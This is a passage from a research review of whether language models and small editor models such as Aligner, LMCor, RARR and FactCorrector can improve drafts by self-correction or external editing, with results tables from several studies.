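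## The third view: revision needs new information, whoever does the editing

SCoRe let Gemini gain more from revision, but its training needed a program with access to the right answers. According to the third view, a reviser can improve on a draft only if it has information like this that the drafting step did not use, such as a failed test, a retrieved document, a verifier's verdict or labels seen in training. On this view, it matters little whether an editor or the upstream model does the rewriting, since either should do well with such information and badly without it.

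### The argument and how far it reaches

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one at first. They argue that if the model is well trained and the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be the best the model can produce for that prompt. Asking for criticism adds a second prompt, which may bias the model towards an answer that suits the request rather than the question.

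In probabilistic terms, the upstream model draws its draft from π(*y* | *x*), which depends only on the question and the model's parameters. Once those are fixed, the draft is random and gives no further information about the right answer. A search result, however, can contain a fact that is in neither the question nor the parameters.

This proves that a draft is useless to an ideal reasoner, which would already have drawn every conclusion that the question allows. Real models draw only some of them, and the extra computation in a second pass can help them draw more. In Huang and colleagues' own results, GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of GSM8K problems with a single answer and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine independent answers, although the vote used nothing beyond the question and the model.

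The strict form of this view fails even if training labels count as new information. In SCoRe, the same parameters write the draft and the revision, so the draft has already benefited from the labels, yet revision added 4.4 points. This leaves only the empirical claim that models asked to criticize their own answers without outside help usually make poor use of the extra computation.

### Accuracy with and without the right answer

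Huang and colleagues tested this claim on GSM8K, on CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday matters) and on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which the models had to answer from memory. Each model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full sets of 1,319 GSM8K questions and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, and GPT-4 on 200 questions from each.

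They ran the procedure in two ways. In the first, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop once they matched. RCI and Reflexion, two 2023 methods with impressive reported gains, had used correct answers this way. In the second, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. All values are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | Draft | Loop stops at the right answer | One revision, no labels | Two revisions, no labels |
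|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Stopping revision once the answer is right prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but it also rewards guessing. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so picking randomly among the untried ones would correct half of all wrong drafts in two attempts, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 corrected.

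When models revise their answers without labels showing whether those answers are correct, the drop in accuracy depends partly on the prompt's wording. The main prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. When Huang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy fell by only half a percentage point on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, or one question out of 200. There is therefore stronger evidence that these models could not improve their reasoning by rereading it than that rereading did much harm.

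Some earlier gains came from information that the first prompt had left out. In Self-Refine's constrained generation task, the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all the given concepts, and the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for every concept, the first answer covered 81.8% of them, compared with 67% after Self-Refine's revisions. Revising that answer lowered coverage to 75.1%.

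### What a fair test requires

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues restates these objections as conditions. It separates three questions that researchers often treat as one, each of which needs a different experiment.

| Question | The first answer | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model correct itself with its own abilities? | the best it can write, with the same information as the revision | the first answer |
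| Can it do so with outside help? | the best it can write, with that help wherever possible | the first answer |
| Is the final answer better than other methods give? | any | strong methods at a similar cost |

No experiment may use correct answers that a real user would not have. For the second question, a code interpreter is fair because a model can't run a program before writing it. A search engine used only for revision is unfair because the model could have searched before it answered. For the same reason, Kamoi and colleagues say that Welleck and colleagues' results can't be used to answer the second question where the corrector received stronger fine-tuning than the generator. Those results can still be used to answer the third question. Ji and colleagues' comparison of Aligner with a fine-tuned Alpaca-7B can too, so the details of that baseline matter.

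Kamoi and colleagues applied these conditions to papers published up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model improving its answers to general tasks through prompted self-criticism. They did find that self-correction worked with reliable external feedback, with large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few tasks where checking is far easier than answering. If the task is to name politicians born in New York, for example, the model can check each name separately.

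Newer models have weakened the negative finding. Huang and colleagues used models from 2023, and the survey's brief note on later work ends with OpenAI's o1. By 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was revising its own answers to hard reasoning questions with small gains and little damage, and reasoning models correct many of their mistakes as they write. Supporters of the third view can reply that models learned these habits from training that rewarded right answers. But the view rules out very little if any training counts as information.

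### Finding, locating and fixing an error

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that models revise well when given reliable feedback, but that producing such feedback is hard. To see where correction fails, one has to distinguish between noticing that an answer is wrong, locating the first wrong step, and repairing it.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first logical error in each, if there was one. In one solution, the model has to put four words in alphabetical order and leaves out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Human annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the error or reported that there was none in 52.9% of cases.

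They then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the faulty step. A program removed that step and everything after it, then had the model write a different step and continue from there. For comparison, the program did the same at random locations. The table gives repair and damage rates in percent. In the Dyck languages task, the model has to close a string of brackets in the right order.

| Task | Repaired, true location | Damaged, true location | Repaired, random location | Damaged, random location |
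|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 6.7 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 11.4 | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| Dyck languages | 18.1 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 15.9 |

Telling PaLM 2 the true location of the error at least doubled its repair rate on three tasks and raised it by about 70% on the other two. It could evidently repair many errors that models struggle to find. The damage comes from solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. Most tasks had only 45 solutions with right answers, so a damage rate of 6.7% means three were damaged.

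Tyen and colleagues estimate that the repair rate exceeds the damage rate on most tasks once a model locates errors with 60–70% accuracy. By the formula for a single revision, that is enough to raise accuracy only if no more than half of the drafts are right, so a strong upstream model would need a better locator. They also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to locate errors, and it was right 6% to 38% of the time on tasks absent from its training. It did better than the prompted large model on four of the five tasks but fell far short of 60–70%. Later models still had difficulty locating errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found this even when models could see a correct solution while they looked for the mistake.

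#### When hints make things worse

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) seems to contradict Tyen and colleagues. Li gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, kept the wrong answers, and tested whether the models recognized them as wrong and could repair them with and without a hint about where the error was.

| Model | Wrong drafts | Recognized as wrong | Repaired without hint | Repaired with hint |
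|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |

Hints hurt GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. According to the abstract, they also hurt DeepSeek, but DeepSeek repaired three more problems with the hint than without it, and 30 errors are too few to tell whether the hint helped.

Most of the conflict probably comes from who supplied the error location. Tyen and colleagues used human labels, while in Li's experiment each model guessed the location of its own error. A wrong guess points the model to a correct step, as the random locations did in the earlier study. Tyen and colleagues also deleted the faulty passage, so PaLM 2 could not rely on it, whereas Li's models revised with the whole wrong solution still in context. Li mentions both poor guesses and the models' tendency to keep their old reasoning as possible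 causes. Giving the same models human labels in the same prompt would show which matters more.

The two studies also use different baselines. Tyen and colleagues measure gains over the draft, so repairs at random locations still count, while Li compares revision with hints to ordinary revision. Revision with a poor hint can therefore fix some drafts and still do worse than revision without a hint.

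In Li's tests, Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 errors after recognizing only 15 as wrong, so it must often have solved the problem again from scratch without noticing the mistake. Because Li tested only wrong drafts, a model that called every answer wrong would have had a perfect recognition score. GPT-3.5's score of 137 out of 168 is therefore weak evidence of its judgment without the number of right answers it would also have rejected.

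Li also proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. Consistent with this, DeepSeek had the lowest repair rate without hints, at 16.7%, but the 95% confidence interval (6% to 35%) includes the other two models' rates. Li also relied on the models themselves to classify their errors as shallow or deep.

### Editors that look things up

If the difficulty is finding errors, a system can compare the draft with something outside the model. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) does this with web search. Google's PaLM writes questions about the draft, and a search engine finds relevant passages. PaLM then checks each passage against the draft and edits the draft if they disagree. In one example from the prompts, the draft says that the nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. An article gives about two hours, and the edit changes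 only the interval.

An editor could make an answer fully supported by replacing it with the text of a retrieved page. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the draft the edit keeps. The score is one minus the number of changed characters divided by the draft's length, with a minimum of zero, and it is zero if the edit changes the draft's intent. RARR also rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half of the passage, so it would reject Aligner's tablet edit.

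RARR revised answers by PaLM, GPT-3 and LaMDA, supporting more of their content and preserving more of their text than earlier editing systems did. PaLM did the editing, so it revised its own answers as well as those of the other two models. The procedure was the same for both, as the third view would predict. But under Kamoi and colleagues' conditions, the gain doesn't show that revision itself helped, because PaLM could have searched before writing its first answer.

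FAVA, the system in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), combines retrieval with a small trained editor. The editor receives the draft and the retrieved documents, marks each factual error by type, and corrects it where it can. Its developers trained it on synthetic errors after finding that ChatGPT struggled to make such fine-grained edits from a prompt alone. *FRED* (2025) fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-4 for a similar purpose, and the resulting model detected errors on FAVA's dataset better than OpenAI's much larger o3. Part of that lead may come from training on the dataset's categories, which o3 lacked. Both systems learned to recognize errors through training but relied on documents for the facts.

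#### FactCorrector

Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, present a more elaborate system from IBM, which corrects long answers as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims and replaces pronouns with names.
2. The program searches the web for passages about each claim.
3. A model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and how the passages relate to one another.
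4. A probabilistic model combines these estimates. Each claim starts at a probability of 0.5. If it ends above 0.5 it counts as true, if below as false, and at exactly 0.5 as unverified.
5. A language model receives the answer, the false and unverified claims, and the passages linked to the false ones, and rewrites the answer.
6. The program scores the new version and keeps it only if a larger share of its claims has support. It repeats the process until the share is high enough or stops rising.

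Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared this with a model revising from its own knowledge. VELI5 contains explanations from Reddit and deliberately false answers generated by Mixtral. BIO contains biographies generated by ChatGPT, and ASKHIST contains Llama 3.3 70B's answers to history questions. The table shows the relative gain in the share of supported claims, which is the change in that share divided by the average of the shares before and after revision.

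| Reviser | VELI5, own knowledge | VELI5, FactCorrector | BIO, own knowledge | BIO, FactCorrector | ASKHIST, own knowledge | ASKHIST, FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Granite 4.0 small | 0.31 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.21 | 0.36 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −0.49 | 0.00 |

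On VELI5, three of the four models did about as well without evidence as with it. This is weaker evidence against the third view than it seems, because the drafts were far from the best the revisers could have written and half contained planted falsehoods. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add that the models may have seen the Reddit threads in training. On BIO, evidence made a large difference. Llama on ASKHIST is the only true case of intrinsic self-correction in the table, since Llama had written those answers. Its drafts were already very accurate, and it gained nothing by revising them from its own knowledge and only 0.04 with FactCorrector.

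The scoring favors FactCorrector because the same assessor identifies the errors, decides whether to keep the new version, and measures the result. FactCorrector's score can therefore hardly fall, while the models revising from their own knowledge had no such safeguard. Simpler systems with evidence also sometimes did better than FactCorrector. RAC, which checks each claim only against the passages found for it, gained 0.51 on BIO and 0.12 on ASKHIST with gpt-oss-120b. Access to evidence seems to matter more than the probabilistic model that combines it.

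Two further tests show that revision damages true claims. In one, the revisers received 100 true claims along with evidence for and against them, and another model judged whether each claim kept its meaning. FactCorrector preserved 87% with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama. Without evidence, the figures were 30%, 17% and 17%. In the other, people checked FactCorrector's corrections of 30 answers, which averaged 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones. They judged that it had corrected 67% of the false claims but failed to preserve 28% of the true ones, or about 1.5 claims repaired and 1.2 lost per answer. Some of the lost claims may have been dropped rather than made false.

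#### A deployed correction feature

Microsoft announced a related feature for its Azure cloud service in September 2024. The developer supplies source documents, and a detection model flags any sentence in an answer that the documents don't support. According to Microsoft's blog post *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), each flagged sentence triggers a new request to the generative model, which rewrites the sentence to match the documents or may drop it if they contain nothing relevant. The user sees only the corrected version.

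Microsoft's documentation, *Groundedness detection*, still labels the correction feature a preview. In one of its examples, a medical summary gives the patient's name as Kevin, and the service changes it to Jane to match the source. If the source is wrong and the answer is right, the same procedure will make the answer wrong. Gao and colleagues made the same point about RARR, which can show that a claim has a source but not that the source is right.

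### Critics trained on results

Developers can also supply the new information while training a critic, a model that comments on drafts and leaves the rewriting to another model. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CTRL, a critic for computer programs. Its developers first had a model write programs, ran them, and collected comments written with knowledge of the results. They then trained CTRL on these comments through supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, CTRL commented on new programs, and a generator model, whose parameters stayed fixed, revised them. CTRL earned a reward if the revised program worked.

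CTRL's training uses thousands of test results to teach a general skill at pointing out faults. Supervised fine-tuning alone may not be enough to teach it. *RefCritic* (2025), which trained critics for mathematics, found that supervised fine-tuning improved the critiques but did not make them thorough, and added rewards for accurate verdicts and successful revisions. Aligner's editor was trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

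A successful revision does not prove that the comment caused it, since a model may fix an error just by trying again, as Claude 3 Haiku seems to have done. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore rewards a comment only if it identifies a real weakness, the writing model acts on it, and the answer improves in that respect. The same doubt applies to an editor such as Aligner, which gives no reasons for its changes.

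### What a trained editor inherits from its teachers

Aligner's editor has no source of new information except its own parameters, so on the third view its advantage must come from its training. People and GPT-4 wrote most of the corrections in its training data. A small editor could learn some of what they knew and use it to correct weaker models' answers.

In FactCorrector, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a 5B editor on the corrections in VELI5, which the full system had made using web search. The editor doesn't search and needs only one call. Its relative gains on VELI5 were 0.19, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.08, depending on which of the four models ran the assessor, compared with 0.27 to 0.36 for the full system. Its gains on BIO and ASKHIST were smaller. The editor had apparently learned something general about these answers, but it couldn't look up facts that its training had not covered.

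One objection is that this can't explain Aligner's gains on GPT-4. The 7B editor's versions beat GPT-4's drafts on both safety sets, but an editor that only passes on information from GPT-4 should have nothing to add to those drafts.

We can use Ji and colleagues' results to test the simple version of this view, in which the editor passes on GPT-4's knowledge. If that version were right, GPT-3.5 should have gained more than GPT-4, because it is a weaker model and had no part in the training data. This pattern roughly holds on TruthfulQA, where answers depend on facts. Alpaca-7B gained the most, GPT-3.5 stayed level and GPT-4 lost slightly. But on all four measures of helpfulness and harmlessness in the safety sets, GPT-4 gained about two to four times as much as GPT-3.5. The reply therefore succeeds against the simple version for helpfulness and harmlessness, but not for facts.

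A broader version of the third view can still be defended in several ways. The human annotators may have cared about things that GPT-4 overlooked. Ji and colleagues also filtered the corrections, which adds information. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weak model comment on a stronger model's answers, and keeps a comment only if it is relevant and the resulting revision is correct. This check removes the bad advice, so the stronger model can learn from the weaker one.

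The correction instructions may matter most. GPT-4 had instructions to remove harmful content when it wrote corrections, but not when it wrote the test drafts. The editor may have learned to apply an instruction that GPT-4 could have followed by itself. Huang and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the first prompt worked better than a revision procedure. The equivalent test for Aligner is to compare its edits of GPT-4's answers with the answers GPT-4 gives when its prompt already includes the correction instructions.

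## When a small editor improves a larger model's answers and when it spoils them

Comparing a small editor's answers with those the same model gives alone shows whether the drafts help the editor, while comparing them with the drafts shows whether editing helps the user. One comparison can show a gain while the other shows a loss. For example, if a small model gets 50% of questions right alone and 65% when it edits drafts, 80% of which are right, the drafts raise its accuracy by 15 percentage points, but users would get more right answers from the unedited drafts.

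### The same small model with and without drafts

Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, made both comparisons. Their editor, LMCor, is a T5 model with 250 million parameters. In most of their experiments the drafts came from a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion, about 250 times as many. The procedure has three steps:

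1. PaLM receives a description of the task, up to five worked examples and the input. It writes one draft by always choosing the most probable next token, and four more by random sampling.
2. LMCor reads the input and all five drafts.
3. LMCor writes one answer, which may copy a draft, combine several or depart from all of them.

The editor is trained to produce the reference answer from the task's dataset. Several drafts can be more useful than one because they often contain different mistakes. In a grammar example, LMCor rewrites PaLM's first draft, taking "American" from the second and "the Nobel" from the third. To estimate how much good material the drafts contain, Vernikos and colleagues had PaLM write ten drafts of each sentence, then used the reference answer to pick the best draft or combine the best parts. Both methods beat a specialized 11B model that held the record for the task.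 A real editor has no reference answer, so these results show only how much there is to gain.

For the control, Vernikos and colleagues trained the same T5 on the same data without drafts. The table gives the results on four tasks, where higher scores are better. F0.5 rewards corrected mistakes but penalizes wrong changes more heavily than missed mistakes. ROUGE-2 and BLEU measure how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference text. The translation drafts came from XGLM, a 2.9-billion-parameter model, instead of PaLM.

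| Task | T5 alone | Draft | After editing one draft | After editing five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction (F0.5) | 59.4 | 59.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Restaurant descriptions (ROUGE-2) | 45.3 | 35.1 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-2) | 17.0 | 10.5 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 23.3 | 17.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |

The edited answers beat the drafts on every task, but grammar correction was the only one where the small model, T5, and the large model, PaLM, scored almost the same separately. Combining them on that task worked better than using either alone.

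T5 alone did far better than PaLM on restaurant descriptions and news summaries. It had trained on 35,000 examples of the descriptions and 204,000 of the summaries, while PaLM was given five worked examples of the descriptions and one of the summaries. Most of LMCor's lead over PaLM's drafts on these tasks therefore comes from T5's training. LMCor's summaries were slightly worse than those T5 wrote without the drafts. Vernikos and colleagues suspected that poor drafts had distracted the editor, and that such a small model struggled to read an article together with several summaries.

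To test the first explanation, they trained a corrector on drafts from Pegasus, a model built for summarization. Its edits barely changed Pegasus's scores. ROUGE-1, which compares single words, rose from 45.5 to 45.8, and ROUGE-2 fell by 0.1. T5 alone had scored 38.6 on ROUGE-1, so good drafts helped the corrector by about seven points, if it was the same size as that T5 model.

The restaurant task also hints at what LMCor learned. The task is to write a short description of a restaurant from a list of facts, such as its name and price range. When Vernikos and colleagues removed the facts and gave the editor only PaLM's drafts, it still scored 44.5 on ROUGE-2, compared with 45.6 when it had both and 35.1 for the unedited drafts. An editor that can't see the facts can hardly correct them, except by comparing drafts, so most of the gain must come from rewording the drafts to resemble the reference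 texts. Vernikos and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the answers, so it's unclear how much a reader would value the change. The result fits Ngweta and colleagues' argument that a small editor can learn style much more easily than content.

#### The amount of training data and the size of the editor

Drafts help most when the editor has little training data. With 1,000 examples of grammar correction, LMCor scored about 15 points higher than T5 did without drafts. Yet both scored lower than PaLM's unedited drafts, so LMCor's editing made the drafts worse. LMCor needed about 10,000 examples to match PaLM and more to improve on it.

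Drafts help a larger editor less. When Vernikos and colleagues repeated the grammar experiment with an 11B version of T5, the advantage of having drafts shrank from 3 points to 0.5, because the larger T5 alone wrote better corrections than PaLM. A developer with the data and hardware to train an 11B model could get nearly all of the benefit without drafts from another model.

### Giving the editor better drafts than it trained on

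Vernikos and colleagues trained LMCor on drafts from the 62B version of PaLM. They then gave it grammar-correction drafts from a smaller and a larger version without retraining it.

| Upstream model | Draft | After editing one draft | After editing several drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 48.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| PaLM 62B | 59.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 65.4 | 63.6 | 65.2 |

Draft scores rise by 16.8 points from the smallest PaLM to the largest, but scores after LMCor's edits rise by only 2.2 points with one draft and 3.3 with several. LMCor seems to move scores towards a level a little above 60, so weak drafts gain a lot and the best ones lose. Linear interpolation between the two larger versions suggests that editing stops helping at a draft score of about 63 with one draft and 65 with several, but this is a rough estimate from two models and one task.

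The same levelling appeared in a further experiment, in which Vernikos and colleagues prompted the 62B model with three different sets of worked examples. The drafts scored 59.9, 58.9 and 56.2. After editing, they scored 62.5, 62.3 and 62.9, so the worst drafts led to the best result. The researchers rightly present this as robustness to bad prompts, but an editor whose output depends so little on the quality of the draft also passes on little of the benefit of a good one.

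Giving the editor several drafts nearly prevented the loss with PaLM 540B. Vernikos and colleagues suggest that variety during training keeps the editor from adapting too closely to one model's output. Agreement between drafts may also help, because a correction that appears in all five drafts is more likely to be right than one that appears in only one. An editor that sees a single draft, such as Aligner, has no other drafts to compare it with.

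LMCor also improved drafts from a different family of models. It raised the ROUGE-2 score of restaurant descriptions by Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on code, from 34.2 to 44.8. These drafts were as weak as PaLM's, so the result doesn't show that LMCor can improve a strong model's answers.

### An outside test of Aligner on newer models

*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* includes a less favorable test of Aligner, which serves as a baseline for the paper's Residual Alignment Model. In that method, a small model reweights the upstream model's next-token probabilities instead of rewriting a draft. The researchers trained a 1B Aligner for drafts from Llama 3.1 8B and a 3B Aligner for drafts from Qwen2.5-14B.

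The tests covered general questions, summarization, and helpfulness and harmlessness. For general questions, the training data was UltraChat, a set of conversations, and the test was 805 questions from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The summarization test used TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries, and the helpfulness and harmlessness tests used HH-RLHF. A judge compared each model's answer with a fixed reference, which was GPT-4 Turbo's answer for the general questions, the human summary for TL;DR, and the preferred answer for HH-RLHF.

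The scores below are the percentages of comparisons won, statistically corrected for length. A score of 50 means that the answer is about as good as the reference, since these are not net win rates. Each cell gives the score from Qwen2.5-72B, then the score from GPT-4. A "lightly trained" upstream model was trained on a few thousand examples to format and end an answer. The small model on its own was trained with supervised fine-tuning for summaries and general questions, and with DPO for helpfulness and harmlessness.

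| Task and upstream model | Small model alone | Draft | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1B editor, Llama 8B** | | | |
| Summaries, lightly trained | 37.2 / 39.3 | 60.7 / 65.7 | 44.4 / 47.7 |
| Summaries, fine-tuned | 37.2 / 39.3 | 64.1 / 70.1 | 40.6 / 45.4 |
| General questions, lightly trained | 1.8 / 1.4 | 5.1 / 7.7 | 2.3 / 2.5 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 57.4 / 56.1 | 69.9 / 68.0 | 52.1 / 55.3 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 59.8 / 60.4 | 78.4 / 73.1 | 70.4 / 70.1 |
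| **3B editor, Qwen 14B** | | | |
| Summaries, lightly trained | 48.4 / 57.0 | 53.1 / 59.8 | 53.9 / 58.2 |
| Summaries, fine-tuned | 48.4 / 57.0 | 58.6 / 66.9 | 61.8 / 56.5 |
| General questions, lightly trained | 8.9 / 11.7 | 10.4 / 12.5 | 8.1 / 12.8 |
| Helpfulness, fine-tuned | 61.2 / 62.8 | 57.3 / 61.5 | 57.5 / 60.4 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 61.2 / 62.8 | 72.1 / 74.5 | 59.1 / 60.1 |

On summaries and general questions, the 1B editor did better with a draft than a 1B model did without one, but its edits were still much worse than the drafts. On helpfulness, it scored below the 1B model alone, although the two were also trained with different methods. Fine-tuning the Llama upstream model improved its summaries by about four points according to both judges, but the edited summaries got worse.

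The full experiment tested each editor on eight combinations of task and upstream model, with two judges scoring each combination. The 1B editor lowered the score in all 16 cases. The 3B editor raised it in four, but the two judges never agreed on a gain for the same combination. On summaries by the fine-tuned Qwen model, the score rose by 3.2 points under one judge and fell by 10.4 under the other. The losses on helpfulness with the DPO-trained models are much clearer, ranging from 12.7 to 17.8 points with a standard error under 3 for 300 questions.

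The researchers blame the editor's size. Aligner's small model has to write the whole answer, and with 1B parameters it tended to repeat itself and lose track of long inputs. Their own method raised the score in all of these combinations, for example from 60.7 to 65.1 on Llama's summaries and from 69.9 to 71.0 on helpfulness with the DPO-trained model. Its small model only chooses among tokens the upstream model proposes, so a small model can be safe to add when the design limits what it can change.

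### How much the test counts against Aligner

The researchers had a rival method to promote, so they had less reason to get the best out of Aligner. They tried four learning rates on UltraChat, and Aligner did best at the highest, 0.000001, so its best rate may well have been higher. Their own method did best at a rate inside the range they tried. They also trained their editors for one pass over the data, while Ji and colleagues trained theirs for three. But these points apply equally to the small models that answered alone, so they don't explain why the editor lost to a small model on helpfulness.

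The training data may matter more. Ji and colleagues' annotators and models wrote each correction from a particular draft, often with instructions to change as little as possible. In this test, the two texts in a training pair were not edits of one another. For summaries and general questions, the upstream model wrote the draft and the target came from the dataset. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the pair consisted of a rejected answer and a preferred one. An editor trained on such pairs rarely sees part of a draft survive in the target, so it has little opportunity to learn when to copy. (It did practise copying about 10,000 drafts during warm-up.)

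This defence has limits, since Ji and colleagues also trained editors on HH-RLHF and two other public sets of preference pairs, and reported gains on all three. Yang, Liu and colleagues also got good results from HH-RLHF. But both groups used 7B editors and fairly weak upstream models, Alpaca-7B and Llama2-Chat-7B. Pairs of unrelated answers may teach an editor to improve weak drafts but not to recognize strong ones.

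*Leveraging Importance Sampling* offers a similar explanation. Its editor models learned to turn rejected answers into preferred ones, but in use they received the upstream model's answers, which were often not the kind that people reject.

On helpfulness, the judges compared each edited answer with a preferred answer from HH-RLHF, the same kind of answer the editor was trained to produce. An editor that wrote exactly like its training targets would score about 50. The DPO-trained Llama model already scored 69.9, so its answers were better than those targets. The editor rewrote them into answers that scored 52.1, which is roughly what it had learned to do. An editor of any size is likely to spoil drafts that are better than the answers it learned from. On summaries, the 1B editor scored below 50, which suggests that lack of ability added to the problem there.

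The paper is inconsistent on two details. It describes the smaller Llama model as 3B in the set-up and 1B in the results. The main results give the new method's helpfulness score as 60.0, but an appendix gives it as 65.1, which is the method's score on summaries. Neither inconsistency changes the finding that Aligner's edits scored lower than strong drafts.

### Aligner's own results with strong upstream models

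Ji and colleagues' best-known result with a strong model is on AlpacaEval, where they report that the 2B editor raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%, above the newer GPT-4 Omni's 57.5%. If this holds, a very small editor improved one of the best models of early 2024 on general questions. But the figures appear only in the abstract and conclusion, labelled "community report", with no description of the experiment. With 805 questions, the standard error of a single win rate can be as high as 1.8 points, so the increase is encouraging but not conclusive.

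They also tested the editors on HumanEval (programming), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), MATH and MT-Bench (80 general instructions). The editors had not trained for any of these. The table gives the changes that the 7B editor made, in percent. The last row is an average of the individual results.

| Upstream model | HumanEval | MMLU | MATH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
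| GPT-4 | +1.9 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | +1.9 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +7.5 |
| Claude 2 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +11.3 |
| Eight open models, average | +3.4 | +2.3 | +7.8 | +16.9 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that the editor performs well outside its training tasks. All the changes there are positive, but those for GPT-4 are very small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a gain of 1.9% is at most three of them, and the 2B editor's gain of 0.75% is probably one. On MATH, GPT-4 gained about one answer in a thousand. Its losses on TruthfulQA, described earlier, were two to ten questions. An editor that returned every GPT-4 draft unchanged would have done about equally well on mathematics and slightly better on truthfulness.

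The larger gains for open models are hard to interpret because Ji and colleagues describe them only as percentage increases, which could be relative or in percentage points. Llama2-7B-Chat's gain on MATH, for example, is 12.8%. If it solved 5 problems in 100 before, it then solved 5.6 if the increase is relative, or almost 18 if it is in percentage points. The HumanEval figures are almost certainly relative, since one problem is worth 0.61 points and none of the 22 changes is a multiple of that. The MT-Bench figures are evidently net win rates, since every change is a multiple of 1.25%, or one question in 80. GPT-4's 5.0% therefore means that the edited answers won four more comparisons than they lost.

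The upstream model's size also doesn't reliably predict how much an editor will improve its answers. On TruthfulQA, Llama2-70B-Chat gained between 9.1% and 10.8% from the three editors, while Llama2-13B-Chat gained between 1.0% and 1.7%. The larger model must have made some kind of error that the editors could correct more often.

#### Faults that need little knowledge to repair

The same 7B editor that did not improve GPT-4's mathematics had net win rates above 25% for harmlessness. Ji and colleagues point to GPT-4's tendency to refuse dangerous requests in a few words. These refusals scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the editor improved them by explaining the danger and adding information. Explaining why a request is dangerous usually takes less knowledge than solving a competition mathematics problem.

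Another of their examples shows a 7B editor improving an answer from a model ten times its size. A user complains that their dog has made a mess all over the floor, which it hasn't done in ages. Llama2-70B-Chat replies by asking what might have caused the change and adds, "I'm worried that he might be sick or something," as if the dog were its own. The editor's version expresses sympathy, suggests staying calm, and asks for more details about the dog's recent behavior. Llama2-70B-Chat surely has more knowledge about dogs than the editor does, but its draft failed because it confused the model's role with the user's. The edit is worse in at least one way, because it plays down illness as a possible cause.

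GPT-4 Turbo is the strongest upstream model in the experiments from Ji et al., Vernikos et al. and the Residual Alignment Model paper. None of these experiments used a reasoning model or an agent that acts over many steps. Whether a small editor would improve such a model's answers would depend partly on whether the model's remaining faults are more like the reply about the dog or like errors in mathematics.

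### Retraining the larger model on edited answers

Developers can also retrain the upstream model on an editor's answers. Ji and colleagues call this weak-to-strong correction when the editor is weaker than the upstream model. The idea responds to earlier OpenAI research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, in which a weak model labels training examples and a stronger model learns from the labels. Ji and colleagues' weak model edits an answer that the strong model has written, so it doesn't have to produce one from scratch.

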